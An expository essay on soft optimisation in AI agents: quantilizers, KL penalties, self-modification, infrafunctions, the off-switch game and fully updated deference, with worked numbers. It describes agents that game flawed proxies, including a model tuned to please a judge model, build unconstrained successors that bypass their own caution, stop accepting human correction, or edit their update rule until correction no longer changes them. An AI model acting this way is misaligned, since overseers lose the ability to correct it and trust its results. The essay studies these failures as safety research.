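All these agents lose their softness by choosing well according to their own standards, but an agent can also change for the worse by choosing slightly badly. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfect optimiser that foresees the effects of its changes loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study the same ability in imperfect agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

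They keep the same model, in which the agent chooses its next policy along with each action, and its utility and beliefs do not depend on self-modification. No person can correct the agent. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies later utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a unit of utility a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now, and the highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

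Tětek and colleagues consider four kinds of imperfection:

- An imperfect optimiser has accurate knowledge, but its choices may fall short of the best expected total by up to ε.
- A misaligned agent optimises perfectly for a utility function that may differ from the correct one by up to ε in any situation.
- An ignorant agent optimises perfectly with beliefs that may misjudge the probability of any event at the next step by up to ε.
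- An impatient agent optimises perfectly with a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*.

They measure the damage at step t by the utility that the agent could still obtain from that point but won't. They don't discount it back to the start, so the measure reflects the interests of the people who are there at step t. The table gives the worst possible loss for three of the imperfections, with numbers for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99:

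| Imperfection | Worst-case loss | At step 1 | At step 500 | At step 917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimiser | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 | 1.5 | about 100 |
| Misaligned | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignorant | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The imperfect optimiser begins with the smallest loss but can end up losing everything, because it judges its choices from the start. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)·δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates a total loss of ε can lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. Tětek and colleagues show that the loss can nearly reach this limit, using an agent that earns a utility of 1 at every step until about step 917 and nothing afterwards. With γ at 0.99, this agent gives up only 0.01 out of 100 as measured from step 1, but everything as measured from step 918. With γ at 0.9, the collapse comes at around step 67.

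If the discount factor expresses what really matters, this loss is negligible by definition. It is a serious problem if the designers care about the distant future and discount only for convenience, for example because optimising over a long future takes too much computation. Tětek and colleagues think convenience is the more likely reason for discounting.

The agent in Tětek and colleagues' proof depends less on self-modification than it seems to, since a fixed rule to work for 917 steps and then stop would have the same result. They assume that an agent that can't modify itself keeps choosing within ε of the best in every situation it reaches, so its loss stays at 0.01. An agent that can modify itself may hand control to a policy for which this isn't true. The result is best read as a warning that an accurate first decision doesn't guarantee that the policies it sets up will be accurate.

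The misaligned agent doesn't get worse, because it has no reason to adopt a policy that is worse by its own slightly wrong standard. It loses at most 0.02 per step, which happens when it rates an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.98 equally and always takes the worse one.

The ignorant agent doesn't get worse either, but with these numbers the bound on its loss is almost all the utility it could obtain, right from the start. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, utility is 1 only while no mishap has ever occurred. One action carries a 2% risk of a mishap at each step and the other carries none, but the agent believes that both carry 1%. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about two thirds of the attainable utility. So the conclusion that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge is about the trend in their losses, which can still be large.

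The impatient agent can also lose a lot. With γ = 0.99, it gives the first 69 steps as much weight as all later steps together, so it may sacrifice everything after step 69 for a full score up to then. In general, if γ halves the value of a unit of utility after k steps and the correct factor is γ*, the worst-case loss is roughly (2·γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*). With γ = 0.99 and γ* = 0.999, that is about 870 out of a possible 1,000. The loss is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself.

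When an agent has several imperfections at once, the bounds add up, and only the part that comes from imperfect optimisation grows with time. These bounds are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that their results don't imply that every such agent will do this badly. In one of their examples, the misaligned agent loses 0.5 on average if the errors in its utility function are random, compared with a worst case of 2.

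The ε in these bounds also differs from an error budget, which limits the average gap between proxy and true value over the base policy's choices. The misaligned agent's ε is the closest to an error budget, but it limits the gap in every situation the agent could reach. A proxy can easily be accurate on average over familiar behaviour and very wrong elsewhere, and the bound of 2 doesn't apply to an agent with such a proxy.

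### From bounded errors to soft choice

An agent that chooses softly because thinking is costly falls short of the best score, so it can arguably be treated as an imperfect optimiser. With the two plans and γ = 0.99, an agent at β = 10 gives up about 0.0045 per step, or 0.45 in total, and the bound reaches 100 near step 539. At β = 5 it gives up 0.40 per step, or 40 in total, and the bound reaches 100 near step 92. But the bound allows for any errors within these limits, whereas the exponential rule makes choices less likely the worse they are. Tětek and colleagues accept that the analysis would be significantly different if errors were random, and they name the information-cost model of Ortega and colleagues as one to study in future. No later paper appears to have done that analysis.

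A rough calculation suggests that soft choice would still protect the agent from serious harm that comes soon, but would offer little protection against harm far in the future. Suppose that the agent picks its next policy by the exponential rule, and compare a harmful policy with a harmless one that has the same base probability. If the harmful policy lowers the expected discounted score by L, it is exp(−βL) times as likely as the harmless one. At β = 5, a loss of 2 makes it about 22,000 times less likely, so the agent rarely picks a policy that does it serious harm soon. But a policy that works for 917 steps and then fails completely has a loss of only 0.01, because the failure is so heavily discounted, and is only 5% less likely than the harmless one. Whether the agent drifts then depends mainly on how often its base policy proposes changes of this kind.

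Tětek and colleagues also ask whether an agent that knew its own limits would be more reluctant to modify itself. They point out that its reasoning about those limits would be prone to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning.

A later paper, *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), studies long chains of self-modification without the information-cost model. It considers learning systems that switch their own learning rules when limited evidence favours a switch. Each switch may fit chance features of the evidence, so an agent can improve on its tests while getting worse in general. The paper proves that learning guarantees that hold for any source of data survive if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could reach by modifying itself. Capacity is, roughly, how many different patterns a family of models can fit. As with the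 drift in β, limiting each change separately isn't enough.

An agent or its designers could also test each proposed successor and accept only those that are better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no test can do this perfectly in general. A test has to give an answer in finite time, but whether a program is better may depend on behaviour that goes on without limit. Their proof constructs a program that runs the test on itself, fails if the test approves it, and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. The result also covers tests that use random numbers, if they have to be right at least two thirds of the time on every program, and searches that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if they can read the code that generates the list.

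The theorem rules out a test that accepts every improvement and nothing else. A test that rejects everything never accepts a bad successor, so an agent that cares more about staying soft than about improving can still be safe, though it will miss some good changes.

Perfect testing is possible if the number of candidates and each one's running time are limited, because the agent can then try them all. But the guarantee covers only what happens within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises and the true score falls at every round. Likewise, a test that ran each candidate for 500 steps would give a perfect score to the agent that stops working at step 917.

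## What if the agent is soft because it distrusts its proxy?

An agent may stay near its base policy even if thinking costs it nothing, because its score is only a proxy and the options that score highest may be the ones the proxy overrates most. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its score counts only its winnings, so more computation will help it find more profitable trades but won't make the score account for a crash.

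Doubting the score isn't enough to make an agent soft, however. It depends on what kind of doubt the agent has.

### Why ordinary uncertainty leaves the agent hard

Suppose the agent with two plans thinks the rare plan is probably worth 1 but has a probability w of being worth −4, and it knows the ordinary plan is worth 0. On average the rare plan is then worth 1 − 5w. If w is 10%, the average is 0.5 and the agent always takes the rare plan. If w is 30%, the average is −0.5 and the agent never takes it. At exactly 20% the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to prefer a random mixture to either plan.

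The same holds for any number of options and any number of possible true utilities. Ortega and Lee point out that an agent that maximises expected utility can always do as well as possible by picking a single option. An agent that is uncertain about the true utility maximises an average over the possible utilities instead of the proxy U, and cheaper computation makes it better at doing so.

The average can still be a useful correction. Suppose that the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy adds a random error to each. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, an option with a proxy score of u is worth u/2 on average. The agent then expects half of each score but ranks the options as before. Now suppose that for 1% of the options the error has a standard deviation of 10. An option that scores 4.3 is worth about 1.9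 on average, while one that scores 7 is worth less than 0.1, because such a high score almost certainly comes from a large error. The agent now avoids options with suspiciously high scores. It is still a maximiser, though, and its designers should want it to be one if its beliefs are right.

An agent has reason to be soft when its beliefs about the possible utilities are unreliable. Someone has to supply the initial probabilities, and the highest-scoring options tend to lie where the designers have the least experience, so the agent's choice depends heavily on a guess. Averaging over all the possible utilities also usually takes far too much computation, so in practice the agent would maximise a rough estimate of the average. That estimate is a new proxy, and a hard search will find its errors too. Adding probabilities for the errors in the beliefs only creates another proxy one level up.

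Softness makes sense for an agent that knows a limit on the size of its proxy's errors but has no trustworthy probabilities for where they lie. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Designers are often in this position because they can check a proxy against ordinary behaviour and find that it is nearly right on average, but still learn little about any one rare option.

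### Planning for the worst

Let V be the true value and ε the error budget, so that

Σ Q(x) · |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε

The whole error budget ε could fall on one option. If the base policy takes that option with probability m, its true value could be as much as ε/m below its score. When ε is 0.005, the proxy can overrate an option that the base policy takes half the time by at most 0.01. The limit rises to 0.5 for an option taken once in a hundred decisions, and to 5,000 for one taken once in a million.

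An agent that plans for the worst assumes that the errors lie wherever they would hurt it most, which is on the option whose probability it has raised by the largest factor. The value it can guarantee is therefore

E[U] − ε · (the largest value of P(x)/Q(x))

This gives the agent a reason to randomise, which ordinary uncertainty couldn't do. Suppose the rare plan has a hundred variants that all score 1, each with base probability 0.0001. If the agent always picks the same variant, it may lose up to 50. If it picks one at random, it loses at most 0.5 on average, because it has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the variant with the error. This limit applies only to the average loss, and the agent may still pick the bad variant.

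A quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under Q, so it loses at most ε/q. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it guarantees

1 − q/2 − ε/q

which is highest at q = √(2ε). With an error budget of 0.005, the agent chooses from the top 10%. It scores 0.95 if the proxy is accurate and is sure of 0.90 if it isn't.

Distrust doesn't always produce softness. With only the two original plans, taking the rare one with a probability p above 0.01 guarantees p·(1 − 100ε). The agent therefore always takes it if ε is below 0.01 and keeps to its base policy if ε is above 0.01. In this example, an agent that pays for draws has the same threshold, a price of 0.01 per draw.

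### In what sense a quantilizer is optimal

Jessica Taylor proved that no other way of choosing has a better guarantee than the right quantilizer. Let t be the largest factor by which a list of choice probabilities P raises any option above its base probability. The errors may all lie on that option, so the agent can lose εt. Among lists that raise no option by more than a factor of t, the one with the highest expected score gives the top-scoring option t times its base probability, then does the same for the next option, and so on until the probability runs out. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. So for every P there is a quantilizer with the same worst-case loss and at least as high an expected score.

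The exponential rule does worse by this standard. With evenly spread scores, it makes the best options about β times as likely as they are under Q, so its guarantee is 1 − 1/β − βε. This is the formula for an agent that pays for draws, with ε in place of c. When ε is 0.005, the guarantee is at most 0.86, compared with 0.90 for the quantilizer.

Taylor's theorem is about the value guaranteed to an agent that knows only the error budget. If the errors are unrelated to the scores, an agent that optimises harder does better. The theorem also holds only with the right kind of limit on the errors, as Carey shows by varying that limit.

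In Carey's version, overrated and underrated options can cancel out in the average. Suppose the proxy can underrate options by up to 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer ignores the lower 90% of the base policy's behaviour, so underrated options there can offset overrated ones in the top 10%. With a budget of 0.005, the loss can then reach 0.95 instead of 0.05. If there is no limit on how much the proxy can underrate an option, only an agent that copies the base policy has any guarantee. The error budget defined above avoids this problem because it counts errors in both directions. Designers have to measure it that way too, because a small average difference between proxy and true value isn't enough.

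The agent may also know a limit on how far the proxy can overrate any single option. If that limit is 0.02, a maximiser is guaranteed at least 0.98, and softness is a waste. With evenly spread scores and an average-error budget of 0.005, a maximiser's guarantee beats the soft agent's 0.90 whenever the limit is below 0.10. So the case for softness requires a proxy that is nearly right on average but might be badly wrong about some options.

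Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The proxies were deliberately flawed; the hopping robot's measured how far it leaned forward. Agents trained to maximise the proxies got high proxy scores and low true ones, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat them in all three tasks. Only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly improved on plain imitation of the demonstrations, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The experiments therefore support staying near the base policy more than they support any particular way of departing from it.

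### When the proxy is only correlated with the truth

Designers may not know an average error in units of score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) asks only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the base policy's behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case under this condition. If we measure both scores in standard deviations from the base policy's average, the agent is sure to improve on the base policy by at least

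r · E[U] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[U]²)

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over Q of the squared difference between P(x)/Q(x) and 1. For a quantilizer it is 1/q − 1, so it grows much faster than the KL divergence as the agent becomes less soft.

Even a 0.9 correlation between the proxy and the true objective gives little protection to an agent that optimises hard. With evenly spread scores, choosing from the top half guarantees an improvement of 0.56 standard deviations over the base policy. Choosing from the top 10% guarantees only 0.29, and choosing from the top 1% may leave the agent 2.7 standard deviations worse off than the base policy. Liu and colleagues note that options the base policy never takes can be arbitrarily bad, whatever the correlation.

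The best response to this kind of ignorance is to make the ratio P(x)/Q(x) rise linearly with the option's score above some cut-off, rather than to use a quantilizer. The right form of softness therefore depends on what the designers know about the errors.

### The KL penalty as an opponent

The KL penalty corresponds to yet another belief about the errors. As Ortega and Lee proved, it is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extend the result to series of decisions and to other penalties. In their form, for a single decision,

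−(1/β) · KL(P‖Q) = min over C of { −Σ P(x)·C(x) + (1/β)·(Σ Q(x)·exp(βC(x)) − 1) }

C(x) is the amount that the opponent subtracts from option x. The sum with the exponential is the opponent's cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best attack:

C(x) = (1/β) · ln( P(x)/Q(x) )

With two plans and β = 2, the opponent takes 0.97 from the rare plan and adds 0.03 to the ordinary one. Both plans are then worth 0.03, which equals the agent's free energy.

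The free energy is therefore a guarantee, like the quantilizer's. The agent receives at least that much, on average, whenever the true value V satisfies

Σ Q(x) · exp( β·(U(x) − V(x)) ) ≤ 1

Under this condition, the proxy can overrate an option with base probability m by at most (1/β)·ln(1/m). For an agent that finds thinking costly, 1/β was the utility given up per nat. Here it is the extra overrating that the agent allows for each time an option becomes about 2.7 times rarer. As β grows, the agent guards against a smaller set of errors. Brekelmans and colleagues confirm that a stronger penalty makes an agent more robust, although plots in an earlier paper had suggested that it might make the agent less so.

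The KL penalty and the error budget imply very different fears about rare options:

| Base probability of the option | Most it can be overrated, error budget of 0.005 | Most it can be overrated, KL penalty at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 6.9 |

An agent with the KL penalty is more careful than the quantilizer about fairly rare options and far less careful about extremely rare ones. This matters if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The average of exp(β·error) over the base policy is then infinite for every positive β, so the guarantee does not hold at any temperature.

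Suppose the proxy overrates some useless option by a million, and the base policy takes it once in a trillion decisions. An agent that takes this option with probability 0.001 raises its average proxy score by 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the base policy. Under the base policy, the option adds only 0.000001 to the average error, and a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most once in 100 billion decisions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward at little KL divergence while being no more useful than the base model. It also proves that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The paper's measurements of reward models are consistent with light tails, but it notes that future sources of reward may be different.

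If the errors have a known range, the KL divergence does limit the damage. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest errors. Moving from Q to P adds at most M·√(KL/2) to the average error (Wahi 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). This bound is 0.2M at 0.08 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches M, which the increase could never exceed anyway, so it is useful only for quite soft agents.

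Wahi also objects to treating distance from the base policy as a measure of danger. A proxy that overrates every option by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so an agent can maximise it without harm. But even a small departure from the base policy may run into one of the proxy's errors. Wahi is right, so a distrustful agent will penalise many harmless departures unless it knows more about where those errors are.

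Under this reading, designers also have to adjust β to the scale of the scores. If every score and every error becomes five times as large but β stays the same, the agent trusts its proxy five times as much, even though the proxy is no more reliable.

### Price and distrust together

A real agent may have both reasons for softness. In the model with evenly spread scores, an agent that pays c per draw spends c/q to find an option in the top fraction q, and an error budget of ε may cost it a further ε/q. The agent is sure of a net value of

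1 − q/2 − (ε + c)/q

which is highest at

q = √(2(ε + c)), with a net value of 1 − √(2(ε + c))

The price of computing and the agent's distrust of its proxy enter the formula in the same way because the loss from each grows with the number of draws. Each extra draw costs c and gives the agent another chance to come across an overrated option.

The next table shows three agents before and after the price per draw falls to a hundredth of its old level:

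| Price per draw (c) | Error budget (ε) | Best q before | Best q after | Net value before | Net value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The agent that is soft only because draws are costly and the one that is soft only because it distrusts its proxy both start by picking at random from the top 10%. The price cut makes the first agent optimise much harder and gain 0.09 per decision. The second already had free draws, so it gains nothing. The agent with both reasons gains 0.04, and its q stops falling just above 0.10.

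If processors that cut the price a hundredfold cost 5, the paying agent recovers the money after 56 decisions and the agent with both reasons after 123. If a second hundredfold cut also cost 5, the paying agent would need 556 decisions to recover the money. The agent with both reasons would need about 10,000, because it would gain only 0.0005 per decision.

The paying agent's softness also happened to protect its designers. Suppose its proxy had an error budget of 0.005, which the agent ignored. While it chose from the top 10%, its true value before search costs averaged at least 0.90. Once it chooses from the top 1%, its proxy score rises from 0.95 to 0.995, but the guaranteed minimum for its average true value falls to about 0.50.

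Distrust also limits the effect of higher stakes. If all scores and errors are k times as large and the price per draw stays the same, the best q is √(2(ε + c/k)). With an error budget ε of 0.005, q never goes below 0.10, because the possible losses from error grow along with the gains.

A better search method doesn't remove the limit either. If each halving of the options reduces net value by 0.005, an error budget of 0.005 raises the best q from 0.014 to about 0.11. The net value is then 0.88, compared with 0.86 from blind draws. But the search has to end with a random choice among the top options. Blind sampling from Q is already random, but an efficient search may return the same option every time, and the guarantee is then lost.

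### What distrust doesn't limit

Distrust limits how much the agent searches on each decision, but the agent still benefits from lowering the cost of that search. Suppose spending I on processors brings the cost per draw to 0.005/I. An error budget of 0.005 then lowers the best amount to spend from about 14 to about 7 with a thousand decisions ahead, and from about 1,400 to about 220 with a million. The distrustful agent still buys more processors as its future lengthens, but it uses them to make the same ten or so draws per decision at a lower cost.

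The agent could also use computation to study the proxy's errors. If it is soft both because thinking is costly and because it distrusts its proxy, a hundredfold cut in the error budget is worth 0.04 per decision at the old price of draws, the same as a hundredfold cut in the price. After the price has fallen, the cut in the error budget is worth 0.09. Together the two cuts are worth 0.13, so each makes the other more valuable. An agent that has lowered its price of draws has a stronger reason to find out where its proxy is wrong, and once it trusts the proxy more, it will want to search harder again.

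Computation can reduce some parts of the error budget more than others, depending on where the errors come from. If the agent doesn't know whether a set of trades will cause a crash, it may be able to simulate the market. If it doesn't know how much its designers mind a crash, it has to ask them or find other evidence. Wahi describes a system in which one language model judged another's explanations of the defects it found. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by getting the model to use words the judge favoured. The system was no more precise at finding defects. Discovering this took a separate measure of the task, and running the same judge on more outputs would not have revealed it.

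The agent may also want computation so that it can make more decisions. If each decision is worth at least 0.90, a copy of the agent that makes another thousand decisions adds at least 900. That is ten times what the paying agent gained from cheaper draws over a thousand decisions. The possible losses from error grow from 0.05 on one decision to 50 over a thousand, but the agent has already subtracted them.

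That sum assumes that the harms of separate decisions add up. Some harm may come only from a combination of choices that are each harmless alone. A 0.1-quantilizer can make each choice ten times as likely as the base policy would, so it can make a pair of choices a hundred times as likely and a series of ten choices ten billion times as likely. To keep the factor at ten, it has to treat the whole series as one decision and pick at random from the top 10% of complete series, which makes it much softer on each choice.

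Distrust does matter for the purchase of processors itself if the purchase is unusual. With an error budget of 0.005 for that decision, a purchase that the base policy makes once in a million decisions could be worse than it looks by 5,000. A 0.1-quantilizer makes that purchase at most once in 100,000 decisions. The KL penalty at β = 2 was only 6.9 for the same purchase.

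## Does distrust-based softness survive self-improvement?

An agent that is soft because it distrusts its proxy expects no gain from optimising harder, so it seems to have no reason to build a maximiser. The usual objection is that, under any ordinary utility function, a random choice between plans is never better than the best of those plans. An agent that picks at random from its top 10% of plans would then do better by rewriting itself to stop choosing at random, so it would stay soft only until it could edit its own code. Infrafunctions are an attempt to avoid this objection by changing what the agent maximises.

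### A goal that favours random choice

An infrafunction is a set of utility functions. An agent that has one judges each list of choice probabilities by the function in the set that rates it lowest. Suppose the agent can choose A or B, and its set contains one function that scores A as 1 and B as 0, and another that does the reverse. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its guaranteed expected score is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Choosing either option for certain guarantees 0, while tossing a coin guarantees 0.5, the most the agent can get.

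With a single utility function, the expected score follows a straight line as p goes from 0 to 1, so it is highest at one end. With several utility functions, the worst-case score at each p is the lowest of several straight lines, and it can peak in the middle. *Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that, under mild technical conditions, concave (hill-shaped) ways of scoring lists of probabilities correspond exactly to worst cases over sets of utility functions. The free energy is concave, so the agent with a KL penalty also has an infrafunction, whose set contains the true values that the free energy's guarantee covers.

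The quantilizer belongs to a whole family of cases. Suppose the agent knows only that

( Σ Q(x) · |U(x) − V(x)|ⁿ )^(1/n) ≤ ε

for some n of at least 1. The best list of probabilities is then proportional to

Q(x) · max(U(x) − b, 0)^(n−1)

where b is a cut-off. At n = 1 the condition is the error budget and the exponent is 0. Every option above the cut-off becomes more likely by the same factor, which is what a quantilizer does. At n = 2 the factor rises in proportion to the distance above the cut-off. As n grows without limit, nearly all the probability goes to the top option. With evenly spread scores and ε = 0.005, the results are:

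| What the agent knows about the errors | n | Best way to choose | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their average size is at most 0.005 | 1 | At random from the top 10% | 0.90 |
| Their root-mean-square size is at most 0.005 | 2 | From the top 4%, favouring the highest scores | 0.96 |
| None is larger than 0.005 | infinite | Always the top option | 0.995 |

*Infrafunctions Proofs* rigorously proves the size of the worst-case loss. It derives the best list of probabilities only to "a physics level of rigor", by arguing that moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the list.

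An agent with an infrafunction over outcomes has no reason to hand control to an ordinary maximiser. In the example with A and B, a successor that maximises only one of the utility functions guarantees 0, while one that tosses a coin guarantees 0.5. But the agent does equally well if it tosses the coin itself and then builds a successor that always picks the option that came up, because the outcomes are equally likely either way. So the agent has a reason to preserve the probabilities of the outcomes, but the theory doesn't require every successor to be soft.

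### Staying consistent over time

An agent that plans for the worst can also disagree with its later self. Suppose a fair coin decides which situation the agent will face. On heads, it has no choice, and the result scores 1 on the first utility function and 0 on the second. On tails, it chooses between A and B as before.

Before the toss, the agent should plan to choose B after tails. The first utility function then gives it 1 after heads and 0 after tails, and the second gives the reverse, so its expected utility is 0.5 by either. If it reconsidered after tails, it would toss another coin between A and B, and that plan is worth only 0.25 by the second utility function. An agent that would reconsider in this way has a reason, before the first toss, to rewrite its later self.

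The theory prevents this with a special update rule. After each observation, the agent multiplies every utility function in the set by the probability of having reached that point, then adds a constant for how well the agent would have done, by that function, in the situations that didn't come about. In the example, the first function gets an extra 0.5 and the second gets nothing, so the agent chooses B. *Infrafunctions Proofs* shows that an agent using this rule does at least as well, by its original standard, as it would by switching to any other utility function or infrafunction. The agent has to keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose, which is an awkward requirement for a real system.

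The result means that the agent doesn't want a different goal, but its choices don't necessarily stay soft, since after tails it picks B for certain. One reader of the theory objected on these grounds that, rather than consistency, people want an agent that almost never follows a plan that gets round its own protection against a flawed proxy, for example by building an optimiser that doesn't randomise.

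### What the error budget assumes

The same reader pointed out that an ordinary quantilizer already has that property if its error budget holds. Suppose the agent chooses a whole policy once, at the start, and some policies build an optimiser whose results are worth 100 less than the proxy indicates. With an error budget of 0.005, the base policy can give these policies a total probability of at most 0.00005, since 0.00005 × 100 = 0.005. A 0.1-quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 10, so it chooses one of them at most once in 2,000 times and loses at most 0.05 on average.

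So the argument for stability depends on the budget, and infrafunctions don't supply one. Simple ways of assigning probabilities to policies don't clearly separate policies that build optimisers from the rest. A rule such as "search for the plan with the highest score and carry it out" takes far fewer words to state than a careful person's habits, so a base policy that favours simple rules may well give the search a noticeable probability.

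Suppose the base distribution gives policies that build an optimiser a total probability of 1 in 100. If each is overrated by 100, the average error is at least 1, which is 200 times the assumed budget. If these policies also have the highest scores, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them 10% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer always does. There may always be some top portion of the ranking where policies that build an optimiser have most of the probability, and a quantilizer with a small enough q draws only from there.

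Computation is a separate difficulty, because a quantilizer over whole policies has to compare complete plans before it takes its first step. A practical agent needs a way to work out its next few actions with as little computation as possible, without building a hard optimiser in the process.

The reader suggested easing both difficulties by drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and familiar policies. When a plan crosses a boundary, the agent assumes the worst case is much worse. For example, a factory's control system might treat any plan that leaves software running outside the factory as possibly 50 points worse than it looks. A successor that scores 1 is then worth −49 in the worst case, and the agent can see this without working out in detail what the successor would do. Designers might be able to teach such boundaries from fairly few examples or from abstract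 descriptions. An agent under pressure to find loopholes would also find fewer in a simple boundary than in a complicated one.

Distrust-based softness survives self-improvement if the agent treats its successors' actions like its own, or if it distrusts unfamiliar states of the world, whoever causes them. The second approach also gives the agent a reason to stop people from inventing things or otherwise bringing about unfamiliar states. An agent that distrusts only its own unfamiliar policies doesn't have this reason, but its designers need to know the consequences of most policies before they can set the bound.

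### Where a trustworthy base policy comes from

Another participant had imagined the base policy as the behaviour of an agent already known to be acceptably safe, such as people working through a particular interface. Such a policy would never include the action "modify yourself so that you no longer quantilize", because people aren't quantilizers. The first reader asked how anyone could know that an agent is safe without running it in the world. Running it often enough to find out means sampling its most dangerous behaviour too.

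If a rare act is overrated by 5,000, the base policy must commit it less than once in a million decisions to stay within an error budget of 0.005. To be 95% confident of that from observation alone, testers would need to see about three million decisions without a single such act. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the act would occur about thirty times during the test and do harm each time, unless the test were isolated from the outside world.

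Using human behaviour as the base policy doesn't settle the matter either. People build successors, so a policy drawn from their behaviour may include doing so. If that policy is equally likely to build a soft successor and a hard one, nothing in the quantilizer's rule favours the soft one, and the hard one will usually have the higher proxy score. Designers also have no direct access to the probabilities with which people act, only a trained model that approximates them, and its errors are likely to be worst for rare acts.

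Designers could allow only behaviour they have checked. The reader who raised the problem thought this would limit the agent's abilities too much. If so, designers have to allow unchecked plans and trust that the dangerous ones are rare, and the error budget expresses this trust.

### Learning what the designers want

Even if designers have a sound error budget, the agent's distrust can shrink as it learns. If evidence about what the designers want cuts the budget from 0.005 to 0.00005, the best quantilizer goes from the top 10% of actions to the top 1%. This is desirable when the evidence is good, because the agent is softer than it needs to be while it is ignorant and becomes more useful as the reasons for caution go away. Everitt and colleagues suggest having agents learn their goals for a related reason, which is that protecting a goal perfectly does little good if the goal was bad to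 begin with.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied a similar kind of restraint with a model called the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose its action to a person who may switch it off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a plan is worth 1 but has a probability w of being worth −4, and that switching off is worth 0. If w is 10%, acting is worth 0.5 on average. Proposing the plan is worth 0.9, because a person who knows its value will stop it only when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4w by leaving the decision to the person, and prefers to do so.

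The gain from asking disappears as the robot learns. At w = 0.1% it is only 0.004, so even a slightly unreliable person cancels it out. If the person wrongly stops 1% of good plans, the robot does better by acting without asking once w falls below about 0.25%.

An agent may accept correction because people know something about its true goal that it doesn't. But learning what they know would serve that goal better than deferring to them, and once the agent has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It is harmless if the agent's way of learning leads to the right goal. If the designers made a mistake in how the agent interprets evidence, it will be confident in the wrong goal when it stops accepting correction.

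A simple mistaken assumption is enough to make an agent confidently wrong about what people want. Suppose it assumes that people choose what they want 60% of the time. It watches a hundred people answer a tricky question, and sixty choose the same wrong answer. If the agent started at even odds, it now puts the odds that people want the wrong answer at about 3,300 to 1. After two hundred people with the same split, the odds are about 11 million to 1. Abram Demski makes the general point in the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski's essay on repeated soft choice. A system that learns from people's choices, and always takes the most common action to be the one people value most, will go wrong wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices.

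More evidence of the same kind makes such an agent less soft without making it safer. Its estimate of w may have fallen to 0.03% while the plan is still bad 10% of the time. It then acts without asking and gets 0.5 on average, whereas it would have got 0.89 by asking the same slightly unreliable person. Designers can more safely let the agent's distrust shrink if they also check the improved proxy against people's considered judgement on decisions the agent did not learn from.

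Designers might instead try to stop the distrust from shrinking. An infrafunction as defined above does this, because the update rescales every utility function in the set but never removes one. The agent acts as if its proxy had a permanent fault. This is stable, but the agent can't benefit from being told what its designers want.

A compromise would be to let the agent learn but keep its error budget at or above some floor, say 0.001, so that it always chooses from at least about the top 4.5%. By the agent's own estimate of 0.00005, however, this floor lowers its guaranteed value from 0.99 to about 0.977. It expects to lose 13 over a thousand decisions because of caution it considers unnecessary. Like the agent that chooses softly to save computation, it now has a restraint that its own beliefs no longer support and a reason to build a successor without it.

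An agent can also lose the ability to learn from correction without meaning to. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds to task reward and human correction. As it edits its own update rule to get more reward, the weight on correction shrinks towards zero. It still performs well and its learning procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. A very flexible learner can also fit each correction exactly, as a special case, and change nothing else.

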